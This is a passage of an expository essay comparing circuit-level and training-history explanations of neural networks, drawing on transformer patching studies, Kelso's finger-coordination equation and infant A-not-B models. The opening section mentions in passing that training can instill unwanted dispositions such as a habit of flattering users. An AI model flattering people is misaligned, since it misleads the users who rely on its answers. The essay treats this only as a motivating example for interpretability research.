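# Circuit, Dynamical and Developmental Explanations of What Training Instills in AI Models

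## Two ways to explain what a model has learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights and run examples through the network, while an automatic procedure makes small changes to the weights to improve the outputs. The trained model can translate a letter, write code or decline a request, although nobody wrote down the steps for doing so. Training can also instill dispositions that nobody wanted, such as a habit of flattering the user.

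Researchers explain these learned abilities and dispositions in two main ways. Some examine the finished network to find the parts that produce them. Others study how the network changed during training, asking, for example, why a change came abruptly or why training produced one solution when others would have fitted the examples just as well. Cognitive scientists had a similar debate about human movement and infant behaviour. Two of the eight cases below come from cognitive science and the other six from machine learning.

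Much of the practical interest is in alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that most current alignment methods work by shaping the data a model trains on. This data shapes structures inside the model, which in turn determine how it behaves in new situations, so a developer who controls only the data controls that behavior indirectly.

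### What happens in training

A training run has few ingredients, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set them out plainly. The architecture is the formula that turns an input and the weights into an output. The data are the examples. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on them; for a language model it is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The learning rule is gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights vary, so each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

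$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $t$ is the step number, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of the data.

Researchers can observe every part of this recipe, recording every weight and gradient at every step. Most sciences can't observe what they study this completely. Simon and colleagues think training is still hard to understand because its ingredients interact in complex ways that are very hard to follow.

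Researchers usually keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so that they can examine the model at earlier stages. They also fix a seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different models. This affects what counts as an explanation. Anyone who averages over many seeds in effect treats the details of a single run as noise, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually much shorter and on narrower data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

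Training is like moving over terrain, called the loss landscape, where each location is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Gradient descent moves downhill. The valleys it finds are often flat in many directions because many nearby settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. This property is called degeneracy, and some valleys have much more of it than others.

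### Inside a transformer

Most of the machine-learning cases concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer in turn reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

A typical layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at one token computes how relevant each earlier token is, then brings over a transformed version of what it finds there. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is already present. Researchers have often traced the recall of facts to MLPs. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$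 as a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the numerical form of the input and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. The sum is what makes transformers convenient to dissect. Each component's contribution is a separate term, and a researcher can take one term out and see what happens.

### Explaining by parts

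A circuit is a set of components, together with the quantities they pass to one another, that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers who give a circuit explanation claim that a particular set of components produces a particular behaviour, and they say what each component contributes. This is a kind of mechanistic explanation, which explains something by its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the full ambition as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Most circuits that researchers have found cover only one narrow behaviour.

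Such claims are testable because researchers can interfere with a running model. In an ablation, they remove a component's output or replace it with something uninformative, such as its average value, and measure how far the behaviour degrades. Patching is more pointed. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and a researcher suspects that one attention head carries the identity of the landmark to the end of the sentence. The researcher runs the model on a matching sentence about the Colosseum, records that head's output, and then reruns the Eiffel Tower sentence with the recorded output in place of the head's own. The rest of the computation proceeds as normal. If "Rome" now gains on "Paris", the head mattered. The size of the effect is

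$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]}))$$

where $S$ is the component under test, $\tilde{h}$ is the substitute output, and $M$ is some score, here the margin of "Paris" over "Rome". If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the head's effect is 3.

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour degrades when researchers ablate the circuit. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from a different sentence. Small circuits are rarely both necessary and sufficient. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, partly because models often have several redundant routes to the same output. Redundancy also makes ablation results harder to interpret, because a model may perform just as well without an attention head it normally uses.

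Ablation and patching are also limited to one fixed set of weights. Barez and colleagues report that the components that implement an algorithm can change over training while the algorithm persists. So a claim about the third head in layer five could be true of one checkpoint and false of the next, even though a more abstract description of the circuit holds for both.

### Explaining by change over time

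A dynamical explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by a law for how its state changes over time, including which states are stable and what moves the system from one to another. A developmental explanation accounts for a property of a trained model by how training produced it.

These explanations involve two kinds of time that are easy to confuse. Training time is the time over which the weights change, and running time is the time over which a model with fixed weights processes an input. A developmental explanation always concerns training time, but a dynamical one can concern either. For example, in 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman studied dynamics in running time by tracing the path of a small network's internal state as the network processed a sentence word by word, with its weights fixed.

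Developmental claims often centre on a phase transition, an abrupt change in a model's structure or behaviour over a short stretch of training or with a small change in conditions. The term comes from physics, where the standard example is water freezing. Machine-learning researchers use it more loosely. A model's behaviour can change suddenly without an equally sudden change in its internal structure.

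The simplest evidence comes from following a training run through its checkpoints. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about 3 million weights and used the local learning coefficient to estimate the degeneracy of the loss landscape around those weights throughout training. They used plateaus in this measure to divide training into five stages, most of which coincided with recognisable changes in the model's structure and behaviour. Other seeds gave similar divisions. But "drives" in the title is too strong, because a third factor could have caused both the degeneracy and the model to change at the same times.

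To identify causes, researchers start several training runs from the same checkpoint, vary one factor, and compare the results. In a 2020 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues varied the random noise in gradient descent. Copies that split early could reach solutions with a region of higher loss between them. Copies that split later tended to reach solutions with no such rise in loss along the straight line between them. Noise therefore affected the outcome most early in training, which no analysis of the final model could reveal.

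### Three questions, and when answers conflict

It is worth keeping three questions apart:

1. How does the model do this?
2. Why did training produce this?
3. What will the model do on new inputs?

A circuit explains how a model produces a behaviour, while a training history explains why the model acquired it. Biderman and colleagues make a similar distinction between asking why a model gave a certain output and asking why it developed the behaviour at all, and they consider the second question more scientific. That seems to undervalue circuits a little, since an engineer with a faulty model may well need to know how it works first.

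Two explanations compete only when they answer the same question and cannot both be true. Data attribution, for example, tries to find which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. One family of methods estimates what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again. Another holds the actual run fixed and estimates how much each example contributed to this particular model. The two families can identify different examples and both be right. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate them.

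Some explanations do conflict, such as those for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps were artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement until answers become exactly right. The rival view was that the models had changed sharply. Both views can't be true of the same jump, and a smoother score can help decide between them. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

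Circuit and developmental explanations are most likely to conflict over new inputs, because either can be used to predict how a model will handle them. Good performance on familiar inputs does not show which prediction is right. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently and behave differently on other inputs. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on standard tests but relied on shallow cues, such as whether a run of words from one sentence reappeared in the other. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced", but it does not imply that the actor danced.

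A circuit analysis of such a model might point to real grammatical processing, while its training history might suggest that the shallow cue was easier to learn and fitted the data well enough. The two accounts predict opposite results for the sentence about the doctor, so running the model on that sentence would show which prediction is correct.

Evidence about how neurons developed during training can also correct mistakes about their function. Studying neurons that respond to only one category of input once seemed a promising way to understand how image classifiers work. Later experiments found that this selectivity could harm performance, and a study of training then identified it as a leftover from an early stage.

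### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities, each harder than the one before, as signs of progress in explaining training.

To *predict* is to say, from how a training run is set up, what some property of the resulting model will be, before the run ends and ideally before it starts. Researchers can already predict the loss using formulas, fitted to smaller runs, that relate it to model size and computing power. Other properties are much harder to predict. For example, without training a large model first, nobody can yet say reliably which passages it will memorise.

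To *intervene* is to recognise during training that a run is heading towards an undesirable result, and to redirect it. Patching, by contrast, alters a finished model only while it processes one input. Angelica Chen and colleagues came close to intervening in 2024 with a model that learns by filling in missing words. Attention patterns that track grammatical structure appeared abruptly, shortly before the model's command of grammar improved. When the researchers suppressed those patterns during training, the improvement came later. This is good evidence of a causal link, but correcting a run that has gone wrong requires more. Barez and colleagues know of no published end-to-end system that monitors a large training run, corrects it and checks the result.

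To *design* is to choose a property in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces it. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to depict women in each profession as often as they appear in official labour statistics. Matching the training data to those proportions does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. Keeping knowledge out of a model has worked better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological hazards out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and it was difficult to add through later fine-tuning.

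Passing these tests does not prove understanding. Someone can predict results by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a working recipe by trial and error, without knowing why either works. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the three abilities as necessary signs of a good theory. The tests also lean towards developmental explanations, as one might expect, since the group wants more research on training. A circuit explanation can still have some success on them, for instance if researchers can use it to decide what to monitor during a run or to predict what the model will do on an unfamiliar input.

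All three tests apply to each of the eight cases. The two cases from cognitive science have no training run to redirect, so their tests are looser and cover whether the explanation forecast a behaviour nobody had yet observed, and whether experimenters could use it to change or produce that behaviour. In every case, it matters whether the forecast came before the result. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs in AI models comes from researchers who studied the finished mechanism and then looked for traces of it in earlier checkpoints.

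## Finger movements: whether a law of change explains without parts

In 1984 J. A. Scott Kelso, who studies how people coordinate their movements, published an experiment on finger wagging. People wag their two index fingers like windscreen wipers, both going left and then both right, and gradually speed up. At a critical rate, without being told to, they switch to a mirror-image pattern, with the fingertips moving inwards together and then outwards together. When they slow down again, the wiper pattern does not come back. People who start with the mirror-image pattern stay in it at any speed.

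The standard explanation of the switch is an equation for a single quantity, with no term for any muscle, nerve or brain region. It is about as purely dynamical as an explanation can be, and philosophers of cognitive science have argued since the 1990s over whether it explains anything. The equation covers running time, the seconds over which the fingers move, but not how people learned to move them.

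### The equation

Each finger repeats a cycle, and its phase is how far through the cycle it is, measured as an angle. The relative phase $\phi$ is the difference between the two fingers' phases. It is 0 in the mirror-image pattern, which researchers call in-phase because both fingers bend at the same time. It is $\pi$ (180 degrees) in the wiper pattern, or antiphase, where one finger bends as the other straightens. Physicists call such a quantity an order parameter because it sums up what a system with many parts is doing and its value changes abruptly at a transition.

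Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, proposed that the relative phase moves downhill on a landscape $V$:

$$V(\phi) = -a\cos\phi - b\cos 2\phi$$

$$\dot\phi = -\frac{dV}{d\phi} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers and $\dot\phi$ is the rate at which the relative phase changes. This is much the same downhill rule as gradient descent, with one angle in place of all a network's weights. The valleys are the patterns the fingers can sustain, because the relative phase returns to the bottom after a small disturbance. The shape of the landscape depends only on the ratio $b/a$, which falls as the fingers speed up.

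To find the valleys, look for places where the slope is zero and the curvature is positive. The slope is zero at both $\phi = 0$ and $\phi = \pi$, because both sines vanish there. The curvature is

$$V''(\phi) = a\cos\phi + 4b\cos 2\phi$$

At $\phi = 0$ this equals $a + 4b$, which is always positive, so the in-phase pattern is stable at every speed. At $\phi = \pi$ it equals $4b - a$, because $\cos\pi = -1$ and $\cos 2\pi = 1$. That is positive only while $b/a$ is above 1/4.

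In this example, $a = 1$. When the fingers move slowly and $b = 0.5$, the curvature at antiphase is $4 \times 0.5 - 1 = 1$, so antiphase sits at the bottom of a valley. When they move faster and $b = 0.2$, the curvature is $4 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.2$. Antiphase is now a hilltop, and the slightest nudge sends the fingers into the in-phase pattern. If they then slow down, the antiphase valley reappears, but the fingers stay in the deeper in-phase valley because nothing pushes them out. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

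Kelso's data already showed all of this when the model appeared, so matching it is weak evidence for the model. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, concede that a model has little value if it reproduces only what its builders put into it. Better evidence comes from the equation's predictions about the moments before the switch.

### Warnings before the switch

As the fingers approach the critical rate, the antiphase valley gets shallower. Write $\delta$ for a small departure from antiphase. With $a = 1$, it changes over time as

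$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{(1-4b)t}$$

The table shows what happens to such a disturbance at three values of $b$, and the height of the ridge between the antiphase and in-phase valleys.

| $b$ (with $a = 1$) | Curvature at antiphase | A small disturbance | Height of the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | shrinks as $e^{-t}$ | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | shrinks as $e^{-0.2t}$ | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | grows as $e^{0.2t}$ | no ridge |

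So at $b = 0.3$, antiphase is still stable, but the fingers should take five times as long to recover from a knock as at $b = 0.5$. The random jitter that is always present in movement should therefore push them further from antiphase. If the jitter is small and its strength stays the same, the typical deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or a little over two. The ridge has also nearly gone, so jitter should sometimes carry the fingers across it before they reach the critical rate.

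A rival account doesn't obviously explain these warnings. Many scientists thought that the brain stores a skill as a motor program, much like a computer program. On that view, the brain might simply switch from the antiphase program to the in-phase one once the movement passes a certain rate. Fuchs and Kelso compare this to an automatic gearbox. A car doesn't become unsteady in second gear before it shifts into third. A supporter of motor programs could no doubt add an assumption to account for the unsteadiness, but only after the fact.

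Experimenters then looked for the warnings. They disturbed people's movements at different rates and timed the recovery, which got slower as the switch approached, as the model predicts. The relative phase also fluctuated more, and some people switched early. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, count the growing fluctuations among the signs of lost stability that theorists had predicted. Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988) measured how long the switch takes, and both the average and the spread of these times closely matched the theory. Kelso took part in much of this work, so the verdict of "remarkable agreement" in his review with Fuchs is not neutral. Still, the model's predictions held for several separate measurements, and a curve fitted to the original data would have made no predictions about most of them.

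The equation also extends to limbs that differ. An arm and a leg have different natural frequencies, and the difference adds a constant $\Delta\omega$:

$$\dot\phi = \Delta\omega - a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

Neither pattern is now exact. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $\Delta\omega = 0.3$, the in-phase pattern settles about 6 degrees off and the antiphase about 20 degrees off. When antiphase gives way, the limbs should usually slip in one direction. If $\Delta\omega$ is large enough, no stable pattern remains and the relative phase keeps drifting. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments confirmed these predictions too. In 1990 Richard Schmidt and colleagues found the transitions between two people who were watching each other move. No nerve connects their limbs, so it is hard to believe that the law depends on any particular piece of anatomy.

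But why should speed lower $b/a$ in the first place? Fuchs and Kelso answer this by going down a level. They treat each finger as an oscillator that returns to its rhythm after a knock and swings less widely at higher rates, as real fingers do. Then they couple the two oscillators and derive the law for relative phase, with

$$a = -\alpha - 2\beta r^2, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta r^2$$

where $r$ measures how widely the fingers swing, and $\alpha$ (negative) and $\beta$ (positive) describe the coupling. Faster movements are smaller, so $r$ falls, $b$ shrinks and $a$ grows. This does supply a reason. It stops well short of anatomy, though, because several other couplings would give the same law, and Fuchs and Kelso admit that none of them is very intuitive.

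### Van Gelder's steam engine

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made models of this kind famous outside movement science. In a 1995 paper he asked what cognition might be if it isn't computation, and offered the centrifugal governor, an eighteenth-century device for regulating the speed of steam engines, as an alternative model.

A steam engine has to turn its flywheel at a steady speed although the load and the steam pressure keep varying. One could solve this by computation. A device would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the throttle valve, move it, and start again. James Watt's governor takes no such steps. It has an upright spindle, geared to the flywheel, with two hinged arms that carry heavy balls. As the engine speeds up the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the valve a little. The engine then slows and the arms drop. The angle $\theta$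 of the arms obeys

$$\ddot\theta = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - \rho\,\dot\theta$$

where $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ the gearing, $l$ the length of the arms, $g$ the strength of gravity and $\rho$ the friction at the hinges. At a constant speed, the arms come to rest where $\cos\theta = g/(l n^2\omega^2)$, so a faster engine holds them wider apart. But the speed never is simply given, since the angle of the arms sets the valve and the valve alters the speed. Each quantity is changing the other all the time. Van Gelder thought it misleading to call the angle a measurement or a representation of the speed, and suggested that thinking may be more like this than like the step-by-step device. In 1998 he used the finger equation to illustrate the same approach.

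William Bechtel, a philosopher who defends explanation by mechanisms, objected that the angle does stand in for the speed, because the valve uses it that way. Whoever is right about representation, the governor is an odd example to use against explaining things by their parts, since an engineer would explain it by saying what its spindle, arms and valve each do. Van Gelder was using it to argue against computational explanations. The finger equation raises the harder question of whether a law of change can explain without parts, because it doesn't specify any parts or what they do.

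### The mapping requirement

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, present mechanistic and dynamical explanation as two styles that cognitive science has to choose between. They count a dynamical model as explanatory if it fits the observations and correctly predicts what would have happened under other conditions. In 2011 Nigel Stepp, Chemero and Michael Turvey held that to explain something is to show that one could have predicted it from local conditions and a law-like principle.

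Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim defended this idea in 1948, holding that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws and the conditions that preceded it. In *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, Zednik (2011) agrees that the finger equation fits this pattern but argues that other dynamical explanations, including one about infants' reaching, describe mechanisms.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, reject this approach. On their view, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to the parts, activities, properties or organisation of the mechanism that produces it, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. A model that fails this requirement may still be very useful for description or prediction. Among models that meet it, they think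 those with more of the relevant detail explain better.

The finger equation seems to fail because relative phase and movement rate are both visible to an observer, and neither is an underlying part that produces the movement. According to what philosophers call the "mere description" objection, the equation only summarizes what the fingers do, so it can hardly explain why they do it.

One could object that relative phase is a relation between two fingers, that fingers are parts, and that the requirement allows for organisation. Kaplan also wrote in 2011 that a single variable corresponding to a single part could be enough. Kaplan and Craver reply that variables for the behaviour of the whole system are not components in the relevant sense. Their reply is fair if the mechanism lies in the nervous system, but it is much less clear that the equation fails the requirement if the mechanism is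 a pair of coupled limbs.

### Barometers, flagpoles and gases

Standard counterexamples show that predicting something is not enough to explain it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because low air pressure causes both. If a flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, we can deduce that the pole is ten metres tall, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height.

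Chemero and Silberstein require models to be right about what would happen in other circumstances, as well as to predict. Whether this helps depends on which circumstances they mean. In a sense, if the barometer had stayed high, there would have been no storm, because a high reading would have meant high pressure. But holding the needle up by hand would not prevent the storm. The philosopher James Woodward uses this difference in his account of causation, on which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second.

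The finger equation does far better on this test than the barometer, because when experimenters set the rate of movement themselves, the pattern switches. Meyer (2019), in *Let Me Explain*, points out that Craver's own account of mechanisms relies on Woodward's account of causation, and argues that the same standard, applied consistently, lets dynamical models give causal explanations too.

Craver had anticipated something like this in 2006, writing that a mere summary can also answer some questions about what would happen if things were different. For example, the ideal gas law can be used to calculate correctly that heating a gas from 300 to 330 kelvin at constant pressure increases its volume by 10%. Explaining why the gas expands requires describing its molecules and their collisions with the walls. The law also doesn't show where it will break down, for instance when the gas is about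 to condense.

Zednik uses this point against the finger equation. The equation works where two moving things behave as coupled oscillators of the right sort, but it doesn't identify which things do. Kaplan noted in 2015 that it does not apply to human gait. People's legs alternate at every speed from a stroll to a sprint, and do not switch to moving together as speed increases. Defenders of the law often cite horses, which do change gait as they speed up. But a law that covers horses and fingers but not human legs needs some further explanation of why it applies only to some cases.

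Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, accepts that prediction, correct counterfactuals and wide application are not enough for an explanation. He thinks dynamical models can still explain by giving understanding, which lets a scientist who grasps the model see how the system will behave without working through the details. The finger landscape does this rather well, since someone who pictures a valley growing shallow will expect the fingers to wobble before they switch. Such understanding can mislead, however. Van Eck (2018), in *Rethinking the explanatory power of dynamical models in cognitive science*, objects that it isn't genuine if there is no evidence at all that some mechanism works the way the model describes. In his view, a dynamical model can explain by citing a factor that makes a difference and the conditions under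 which it does so. The explanation need not include the mechanism, but evidence about the mechanism gives people grounds for believing the model.

That seems about right for the fingers. The barometer is a good reason to require that explanations cite causes, but Kaplan and Craver also require them to cite parts. Movement rate causes the switch without being a part of anything. "They switched because they went too fast" is a true causal explanation, though a thin one, and the equation makes it precise. Craver's objection does show that this leaves unexplained why speed has this effect on fingers and not on legs.

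### One model for very different neurons

A case from neuroscience poses a more serious problem for the mapping requirement. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross 2015) discusses class I neurons, a large group of nerve cells that fire slowly when they receive just enough current and then smoothly faster as the current rises. Class II neurons, by contrast, start abruptly at a high rate. Class I neurons are found in the rat hippocampus, in the motor systems of crustaceans and throughout the mammalian cortex, and they differ greatly in their physical makeup. Biologists know of more than 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel.

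So why do they all fire in the same way? In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that every model neuron that begins to fire through a certain kind of transition reduces to one equation:

$$\theta' = (1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\,r$$

Here $\theta$ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and $r$ is the input. If $r$ is negative, the two terms cancel at some point on the circle and the neuron can rest there. If $r$ is positive, the right-hand side is positive everywhere, so $\theta$ keeps going round and the neuron fires once per circuit. Each circuit takes $\pi/\sqrt{r}$ units of time. The firing rate is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{r}$, so it rises smoothly from zero, as in the class I pattern, and doubles when the input quadruples.

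Neither quantity in the equation corresponds to a part of the neuron. The position in the cycle is a state of the whole cell, and the input comes from outside. Adding the details of one cell's channels would make the model worse, because it would no longer cover the other cells. Ross grants that the equation alone might well be mere description, and takes the explanation to be the equation together with the proof that the differences between the cells don't matter.

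Kaplan and Craver had already dismissed the general idea, writing that if other systems show a similar pattern, there are just more things to explain. This does not address Ross's question, which is why the pattern is so widespread. But she does not claim to have replaced the mechanistic explanation of any single neuron, and she says outright that the two explanations answer different questions.

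The same defence is weaker for the finger equation. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a whole family of models reduces to theirs, and specified exactly which models belong to it. Fuchs and Kelso derive their law from one kind of oscillator with one convenient coupling. They show that it fits many very different pairs of limbs, but have no comparable proof of why it should.

### Looking for the mechanism

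By 2015 Kaplan had come to think that much of the dispute rested on a false choice between dynamics and mechanisms. Differential equations describe how things change, and those things can be the parts of a mechanism. On this view, researchers explain with dynamics when they use it to capture the timing of what the parts do. His main example was the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote equations for how the flow of ions across a squid neuron's membrane changes with voltage, but they did not know what let the ions through. Biologists later identified the channels, and Kaplan thought this completed an explanation that the equations had only begun. He also valued dynamical models as a guide to where a mechanism might be found.

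Finding a mechanism is much harder in a person than in a trained network, where researchers can read every weight, but Kelso's group did look for one. In 1998 Viktor Jirsa, Armin Fuchs and Kelso modelled the cortex as a continuous sheet of activity with three special regions. One receives input from sound, one drives the finger, and one receives sensation from the finger. Kaplan and Craver took this as a sign that even Kelso now wanted a mechanism.

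Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, reply that the brain model is entirely dynamical. They argue that its regions interact so strongly that nobody can say what any one does apart from the rest, and that the overall pattern constrains the regions as much as they produce it. This describes the model well, but it counts against mechanism only if a mechanism must consist of separable parts with weak or simple interactions. Kaplan and Craver's requirement does not include that condition, and a model with regions for hearing, movement and touch looks like a fair attempt to meet it.

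Brain recordings fit either reading. Wallenstein, Kelso and Bressler (1995) studied a related switch, in which people moving off the beat fall into moving on it. Before the switch, fluctuations grew in both the movements and the electrical activity at the scalp. This links the loss of stability to the brain but does not identify the parts responsible.

A more promising mechanism may lie in what people perceive. The pattern of stable and unstable phases persists when the two limbs belong to different people, and even when people sit still and judge how steady a moving display looks. Geoffrey Bingham therefore built a rival model around the visual information people use to detect relative phase. Golonka and Wilson, in *Ecological Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, argue that such a model is both dynamical and mechanistic because its terms stand for real parts and processes, including perceptual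 information. The model also leads to predictions that nobody could have derived from the original equation. If stability depends on what people see, changing the visual feedback should change which patterns they can hold, and experiments have found that it does.

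## Infants who reach for the wrong box

Infants between about 7 and 12 months old make a mistake that psychologists call the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy at one place, A, and after a few seconds lets the infant reach for it. After the infant has found it there several times, the experimenter hides the toy at a second place, B, while the infant watches. The infant reaches to A again. Psychologists call this repetition of an old response perseveration.

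Infants rarely make the error if they can reach immediately. In 1985 Adele Diamond tested 25 infants every two weeks and found that the delay needed to produce the error grew by about two seconds a month, from under two seconds at seven and a half months to over ten seconds at a year.

Jean Piaget, who first described the error, thought that infants of this age don't yet understand that an object exists independently of what they do to find it. But the age at which infants seem to understand this depends on the test. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) note that infants seem sensitive to hidden objects at three and a half months in experiments that measure looking, but don't retrieve them until eight months.

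*The dynamics of embodiment* (Thelen, Schöner and colleagues, 2001) explains the error with a dynamical model of infants' reaching that does not appeal to their concepts. Zednik takes this model to describe a mechanism.

### A field of possible reaches

The model represents the places an infant could reach as points $x$ along a line. Each point has an activation $u(x,t)$, which changes from moment to moment, and the infant reaches towards a point when its activation crosses a threshold. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, writes the general law for such a field as

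$$\tau\,\dot u(x,t) = -u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + \int w(x-x')\,\sigma(u(x',t))\,dx'$$

The first two terms pull activation back to a resting level $h$, and $\tau$ sets how quickly this happens. $S$ is the input. The integral adds up the influence of all the other points. The function $\sigma$ is close to zero for inactive points, so only active ones have much influence. They excite their neighbours and inhibit points further away.

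Thelen and colleagues divide the input into three:

$$S = S_{\text{task}} + S_{\text{specific}} + S_{\text{memory}}$$

The task input comes from what stays in view throughout, such as the two hiding places. The specific input is the cue the experimenter gives on each trial by hiding the toy or waving an object. The memory input is a trace of the infant's earlier reaches.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these inputs produce the error. It has only two points, A and B, which don't affect each other and have a resting level of zero. The hiding places add 1 unit at each point. The cue adds 4 units at the point where the toy is hidden, and $4e^{-t/2}$ of these remain after $t$ seconds. Each reach to A permanently adds 0.25 units there. When the experimenter moves the box within reach, both points get the same boost, and the point with the higher level crosses the threshold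 first.

On the first A trial, with a three-second delay, A falls to $1 + 4e^{-1.5} \approx 1.9$ and B is at 1, so the infant reaches to A. After six such reaches, the task and memory inputs alone hold A at 2.5. The experimenter then hides the toy at B, which raises B to 5. An infant who could reach immediately would correctly reach to B. But the cue fades, and B drops below A after about two seconds. By three seconds B is down to 1.9, so the infant reaches to A.

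In older infants, the interaction between points prevents this. Once the points around B are active, they excite one another and suppress activity at A, so the peak at B can outlast the cue. Thelen and colleagues represent an infant's age by the strength of this interaction, which they set to make the model behave like infants of that age. The model therefore covers a few seconds or minutes of behaviour but doesn't explain why the interaction gets stronger over the months.

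### Changing one input at a time

In the model, the cue fades during the delay, so a longer delay should require a more noticeable cue. In the example, the cue has to add more than 1.5 units for B to win with no delay, but more than 6.7 units after three seconds. Later experiments found that infants also needed a more noticeable cue to avoid the error when the delay was longer.

Repeated reaches to A should also make the error more likely. With only two earlier reaches in the example, A's value would be 1.5, and B's would still be higher after three seconds. The evidence for this effect is mixed. Henry Wellman and colleagues pooled the existing studies in 1986 and found no reliable effect of the number of A trials, though some later experiments did.

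Infants make this error even when no toy is hidden. In 1999, Linda Smith, Thelen and colleagues put two identical objects in plain view, drew the infant's attention to one several times, and then drew it to the other. Infants still reached for the first. This counts against Piaget's explanation, because an infant doesn't need a concept of hidden objects to pick up a visible one.

The same group then found that infants who sat for the A trials and stood for the B trial searched as well as 12-month-olds. Standing up changes the view as well as the reach, so this result alone doesn't show which change matters. But infants also avoided the error when experimenters added or removed wrist weights between the A and B trials, which barely changes the view. The memory of earlier reaches seems to include how those reaches felt.

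These results came before the 2001 model, so the model did not predict them. They also do not fit it directly, because the model contains no arm, and a modeller has to decide separately that a reach with a heavy arm leaves its trace somewhere else on the field. *An embodied theory in search of a body* (Munakata, Sahni and Yerys, 2001) questions how embodied the model is.

Diamond (2001), in *Looking closely at infants*, had a different complaint. In the standard task, experimenters switch to B only after the infant has reached correctly to A, but Diamond noted that Thelen's group switched after a fixed number of trials, even if the infant had just reached to B. An infant with no consistent habit can hardly perseverate. This is a good objection, and later experimenters addressed it by separating infants who had reached consistently to A from those who hadn't.

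### Two memories in competition

Yuko Munakata's rival model, presented in *Infant perseveration and implications for object permanence theories* (Munakata 1998), is a small neural network. Some of its units represent the hiding places and the toy. These feed an intermediate layer, which feeds one set of units for looking and another for reaching.

The network has two kinds of memory. Active memory of the current hiding place is activity that the units sustain by exciting themselves and one another. Latent memory consists of changes in the connection weights left by earlier trials. After several A trials, the weights favour A. On the B trial, the activity for B has to last through the delay and overcome this bias, but in a younger network it fades too soon. Munakata represents older infants by strengthening the connections that sustain activity. As in the field model, the modeller chooses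 this change.

The looking units can respond throughout the trial, but the reaching units respond only when the box is near. So the network can look towards B and still reach to A, as infants sometimes do. Its latent memories also make training time and running time hard to separate, because the weights keep changing during the experiment.

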